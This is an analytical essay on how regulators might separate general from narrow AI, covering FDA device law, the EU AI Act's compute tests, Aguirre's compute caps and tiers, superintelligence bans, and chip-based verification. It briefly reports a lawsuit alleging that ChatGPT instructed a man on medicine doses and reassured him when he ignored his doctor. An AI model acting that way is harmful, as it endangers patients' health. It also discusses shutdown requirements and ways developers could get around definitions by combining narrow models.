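OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026. It uses health records that people upload, explains test results and helps them prepare for appointments. OpenAI says the product is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment".

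*Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (Petrie-Flom Center, 2026), by students Quincy Martin and Alex Peile, argues that this disclaimer should not settle the matter. The FDA can infer intent from a product's design, how the maker distributes it, and what the maker knows about its customers. People will predictably ask ChatGPT Health about a lingering cough or a strange mark on their skin. If OpenAI does not build in safeguards against such questions, Martin and Peile would treat the omission as evidence of intent.

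That is plausible for a product that reads medical records and has "Health" in its name. But OpenAI also knows that people ask ordinary ChatGPT about their health, so the same reasoning might make every general chatbot a medical device.

In *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a briefing for its advisers, the FDA said that companies generally do not intend foundation models, the general models on which others build products, to be medical devices. It also acknowledged that a model's open-ended output can make it hard to confirm the limits of a product's intended use. One foundation model could support both a program that finds tumour tissue in a biopsy image and a chatbot that discusses the pathology report.

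Whether software counts as a medical device can also depend on who receives its advice. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the law excludes some software that makes recommendations to health professionals, provided that they can independently review the basis for the recommendations. Dr Chat might therefore count as a device when it advises a patient but not when it gives a doctor the same advice.

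In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on how it should regulate generative AI. The law firm Covington's summary, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), describes a proposed grid with two axes. One runs from software that gives information to software that acts by itself, and the other measures how serious a wrong output would be. Neither axis measures generality. The FDA treats breadth mainly as a testing problem. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (2026) quotes the agency's concession that the range of inputs and outputs "may be too large for such testing to be practical".

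Under this approach, device makers would have to evaluate the finished product, and foundation model suppliers could choose whether to give the FDA information about their models. The FDA also asked how device makers could detect and respond to a supplier's updates. But Covington points out that the FDA's paper doesn't settle whether a given function counts as a device, which is the question that matters most for Dr Chat. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two axes but asks the FDA to leave out tools that fall outside the legal definition of a device. Formal rules may be years away, since the main guidance on AI devices came years after the FDA's first discussion paper in 2019.

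A company can already get authorisation by making a much narrower claim. The law firm McGuireWoods reports that in June 2026 UpDoc announced FDA clearance for what the company calls the first medical software with a language model that talks to patients. IntuitionLabs' *FDA clears first LLM medical device* describes a prescription-only tool that records patients' blood glucose and meals and carries out insulin instructions set entirely by a doctor, so the model does not decide the dose.

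Where the FDA doesn't act, patients may still sue. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice* (2026) describes a lawsuit by David Rosenthal, who says ChatGPT helped him choose medicines, instructed him on doses, and reassured him when he ignored his doctor. He alleges that this broke California law. Such a lawsuit might reach a chatbot that no regulator has classed as a device, but only after someone has been harmed.

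### A rule that public agencies should prefer narrow tools

A government can also influence which systems its own agencies use. In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, Relins and Birks (2026), two researchers at the University of Leeds, propose that British police forces prefer narrow tools where these could solve the problem and the data, methods and expertise to build them exist. A force that chose general-purpose AI instead would have to document why no narrow tool was viable.

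They reason that building a narrow tool makes people do much of the safety work. Suppose a police force wants software that spots burglaries committed by the same person. The developers have to define a match, collect solved cases and count the errors, and can then check whether the errors fall more heavily on one ethnic group. A police force that asks a general model to "find linked burglaries" can skip all of this.

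Relins and Birks also doubt that human review is a sufficient safeguard. If a model summarises 300 pages of evidence, an officer has to read all 300 to find out what it left out, and the summary then saves no time. They want a pause on operational police use of general-purpose AI until researchers have studied how it behaves in particular police tasks.

They concede that many cases will have no viable narrow tool. They also do not claim that narrow tools are always safe, citing the poor record of some narrow systems in criminal justice.

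The FDA would have manufacturers evaluate the finished device, but Relins and Birks say the distinction between narrow and general AI must follow "the model, not the wrapper". They would class Dr Chat as general-purpose AI whatever its maker told it to discuss, and would do the same for any chain of programs in which a general model performs a single step.

The evidence that disguised questions get past written instructions supports their position on Dr Chat. But the rule seems too broad for some other products. If a general model only copies dates of birth from scanned forms, a force can check 1,000 forms by hand and calculate an error rate, as it would for a narrow tool. The rule would also count UpDoc's software as general-purpose, although a doctor sets the dose. Developers have less reason to limit their products this tightly if the rule treats them like open-ended chatbots anyway.

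### By capability: the EU's general-purpose models

The EU AI Act (2024) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks however its provider sells it, and can be built into many other products. Dr Chat's marketing therefore cannot make the model underneath it narrow. The definition excludes models that developers use only for research or prototyping before putting them on the market.

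The difficulty is deciding what counts as "significant generality", since researchers have no agreed measure of it. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 offer an indicative test with two parts:

- Training the model took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic.
- The model can generate language, as text or audio, or can turn text into images or video.

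A common estimate of training computation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. A language model with 10 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^23 operations, which is just over the line.

The test is only a guide, and a model above the threshold can still be narrow. Under the guidelines, for example, a model trained only to transcribe speech, using 10^24 operations, falls outside the definition because it can do only a narrow set of tasks.

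The largest version of the genome model Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion base pairs. That works out at about 2.2 × 10^24 operations, more than twenty times the threshold. But Evo 2 generates DNA, not language or images, so it doesn't meet the second part of the test. A rule aimed at generality could therefore miss a similar model trained on human viruses.

Providers of general-purpose models must document them, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy on copyright. If training took more than 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", and the provider must also assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. None of these duties requires the provider to make the model narrower.

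For Dr Chat, these duties fall mainly on the company that supplies the model. Under the guidelines, Dr Chat's maker would take on the duties of a model provider only if it retrained the model with more than a third of the original computation. Say the model has 100 billion parameters and took 10^25 operations to train. Fine-tuning it on 100 million tokens of medical text takes about 6 × 10^19 operations, roughly 1/55,000 of the threshold. The maker's duties depend on what it sells Dr Chat for, whereas the model supplier's depend on what the model can do. If Dr Chat is a medical device that needs an outside assessment under EU law, the Act treats it as high-risk.

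Duties for new general-purpose models began in August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules for high-risk systems. A delay could prolong the period in which Dr Chat's maker has fewer duties than its supplier.

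Aguirre expects the Act to reduce some risks but sees large gaps. He considers its enforcement over American companies weak, and it exempts military AI. It also doesn't class artificial general intelligence as an unacceptable risk. At most, it could stop a company from deploying such a system in the EU, not from building one elsewhere.

### By computing power: Aguirre's caps and tiers

Aguirre makes computation the backstop of his plan because officials can count it without judging what a model can do. He proposes two hard caps and a lower threshold at which developers must report.

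| | Total for training (FLOP) | Speed when running (FLOP per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting threshold | 10^25 | 10^18 |
| Hard cap | 10^27 | 10^20 |

He estimates that 10^18 operations a second takes about 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, so the speed cap of 10^20 operations a second corresponds to about 100,000 of them. A cluster working at that speed would reach the training cap of 10^27 operations in 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. When he published the essay in March 2025, he believed no developer had yet trained a model with 10^27 operations. He expected the right number to change as people learned more about how capability grows with computation.

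The caps alone do not separate narrow systems from general ones, because they would prohibit an enormous weather model and allow any Dr Chat below the limit, however good it was. Aguirre therefore adds five tiers based on how many of his three properties (autonomy, generality and intelligence) a system has at a high level. The last column of the table below applies the tiers to different versions of a medical chatbot.

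| Tier | Strong in | Before training | Before deployment | Possible medical chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | None of the three | No requirement | No requirement | A basic program that answers a few questions about hay fever |
| RT-1 | One | No requirement | Depends on risk and use | A chatbot built on GPT-4, which he rates as strong only in generality |
| RT-2 | Two | Registration | Approved safety case and independent audits | One with expert-level knowledge that cannot act by itself |
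| RT-3 | All three | Government approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case guaranteeing limited risk, plus a kill switch nobody can remove | One that also orders tests and changes prescriptions unsupervised |
| RT-4 | Any system above either cap | Prohibited | Prohibited | Any chatbot built on such a model |

A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

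Dr Chat could fall into almost any tier, depending on the model its maker rents. This makes sense as a way of grading danger, but the boundary between RT-2 and RT-3 is doubtful. Aguirre counts a system as strongly autonomous if someone can "easily" make it carry out long tasks with little supervision. Developers already turn general models into agents by adding ordinary software, so an expert-level Dr Chat that only gives advice might still belong in RT-3. Aguirre acknowledges that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous.

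Rating generality in this scheme also takes judgement. Aguirre rates MuZero, a DeepMind program that teaches itself to play games, as strongly general, and self-driving cars as not general. Researchers already disagree about how to classify the cars.

Legal liability would add another incentive to stay narrow. Developers of systems strong in all three properties would face strict liability, so they would have to pay for any harm the system causes, even if nobody proves they were careless. Executives could be personally liable for gross negligence. A developer could return to ordinary fault-based liability by showing that its system is weak, passive or narrow. Aguirre defines a narrow system as one that its makers specifically designed and trained for a fixed and quite limited set of tasks. Dr Chat would probably fail that test because its supplier trained the model to do far more than give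 medical advice.

A developer could also claim the exemption by staying below a threshold set at no more than a tenth of the caps. That would exempt many small models regardless of what they do. Aguirre allows for exceptions and suggests that an expert virology system should probably go into a higher tier even if it is narrow and passive.

### Campaigns and bills to prohibit superintelligence

Some campaigners would ban superintelligence and leave narrow AI alone. In *A Narrow Path* (2024), the campaign group ControlAI proposed preventing the development of superintelligence for 20 years. Aguirre says the plan would send all frontier AI development through a single international body and use categorical bans instead of graduated limits. He endorses it but thinks it would need even more political will than his own proposal.

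The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. Its signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The statement welcomes AI tools but gives no threshold for when a system stops being a tool. Leaving this out probably made it easier for people with different views to sign, but it left legislators with the difficult task of setting the threshold.

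*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a September 2026 summary of a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, defines superintelligence as AI with abilities that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that people could easily modify to have them. The definition also includes any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would ban superintelligence, with prison sentences of up to 20 years for violators, and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules.

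The word "match" makes the ban much broader than its name suggests. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) describes a system that exceeds human ability, but the sponsors' wording would also cover one that only equals it. It isn't clear whether the comparison is with an average adult or an expert. If it is with an average adult, a court might decide that companies already sell superintelligence, and the new agency would then have to supervise its destruction. Dr Chat would lose its underlying model, which Aguirre's plan could still allow if it stayed below his caps.

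Cappelletti reports that some employees of leading AI companies support the bill, but that it faces long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress and President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight. A bipartisan bill from July 2026 is much less demanding. It would require developers of the most advanced systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). It would not require them to make any system narrower.

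More than 70 MPs and peers asked the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support a superintelligence ban proposed by the MP Alex Sobel. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The Welsh MP Ben Lake has since called for binding rules on the most powerful systems and an international agreement to control them (Mansfield, 2026, *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate*).

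### Better algorithms and combined models

A cap on computation becomes a weaker limit on capability if the computation needed for a given capability falls. Aguirre cites a study in which the computation needed for a fixed level of performance at image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same were true of the most capable AI, a model that needs 10^27 operations now would need 10^27 ÷ 2.5^n operations after n years.

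| Years from now | Operations needed for the same capability | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^27 | Aguirre's training cap |
| 2 | 1.6 × 10^26 | |
| 5 | 1.0 × 10^25 | His reporting threshold, and the EU's for systemic risk |
| 10 | 1.0 × 10^23 | The EU's guide to general-purpose models |

The cost of a given amount of hardware performance also fell by about 30 per cent a year in the same study. If both trends held, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $1.7 million in five years, and many more organisations could afford it. The rate for image recognition may be a poor guide to other kinds of AI, but the cost of training them to a given level of performance is almost certainly falling too.

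Aguirre accepts this, and says that computation could eventually become "largely irrelevant" as a measure and that governments would then need rules based on risk or capability. Until then, he would let an international agency lower the cap as algorithms improve. If they improved at the image-recognition rate, the agency would have to lower the cap by 60 per cent every year. Each reduction would also affect models that were legal the year before, giving companies a strong reason to fight it. His main defence is that the caps would allow time for safety research and better institutions.

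Developers could get around most definitions by combining narrow models. The EU's definition of general-purpose AI applies to a single model, and Relins and Birks's rule for chains of programs applies only if at least one step uses a general model. A collection of only narrow models could fall outside both, even if together they could do most of what a general system can.

Aguirre's method of counting partly closes this gap. He would add up all the computation that contributed to an output, including the training of every network involved. For a distilled model, the total would include the computation used to train the larger model that produced its training data. But 50 specialized models trained with 10^25 operations each would total only 5 × 10^26, half the cap. The count also stops wherever a person significantly changes the material passing between systems, so a company might reduce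 its total by having employees rewrite intermediate results.

Keep The Future Human would allow some of these combinations. It recommends systems built from AI and traditional software whose workings people can monitor and understand. A combined system could then be both general and highly capable, and its safety would depend on human control instead of narrowness.

### Competition between states and companies

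A country that restricts general AI may fear that a rival will not. Aguirre replies that hardware makes cheating easier to detect than it would be with software alone. One company, ASML, makes the machines needed to etch advanced AI chips, and another, TSMC, manufactures most of the chips. Governments could require designers such as Nvidia to build in several controls:

- A chip could stop working unless it regularly received permission from a regulator or the company that sold it.
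- It could refuse to connect to chips outside an approved list, which would limit the size of a cluster.
- It could reveal roughly where it is by answering a signed message. Light travels 3,000 kilometres in 10 milliseconds, so a chip that replies within that time must be less than 1,500 kilometres away.

Under his plan, the United States would first ask companies to pause any training run that might exceed the cap, then license large runs, and then negotiate an agreement with China and other countries that can make advanced chips. An international agency modelled on the one that inspects nuclear facilities would monitor computation. Members would restrict exports of the best chips to non-members.

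These controls could help governments check an agreement they already want, but can't make them want one. The scheme also weakens if a country outside it learns to make enough advanced chips of its own. Aguirre thinks China and the United States should each conclude independently that superintelligence is against their interests, because neither could control it. He writes that a race would only determine "which nation superintelligence gets first".

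The argument depends on what governments believe. A government that expects to keep control of a very powerful system, or fears a rival's system more than its own, may decide to take the risk. Aguirre concedes in a footnote that the record of preventing major powers from developing technologies they strongly want "isn't great".

Companies face similar pressure, because one that divides its product into narrow, inspectable parts may spend more on engineering than a rival that trains a single large model. Aguirre argues that a cap would reduce this disadvantage by preventing the rival from simply making its model bigger. Strict liability would also make the general system more expensive to sell. Liability would most strongly deter wealthy companies with a reputation to protect. It would do much less to deter a developer that courts can't reach, and no developer could pay for a global catastrophe.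 Aguirre therefore treats liability as a quick first step, to be followed by licensing that can stop a dangerous system before anyone builds it.
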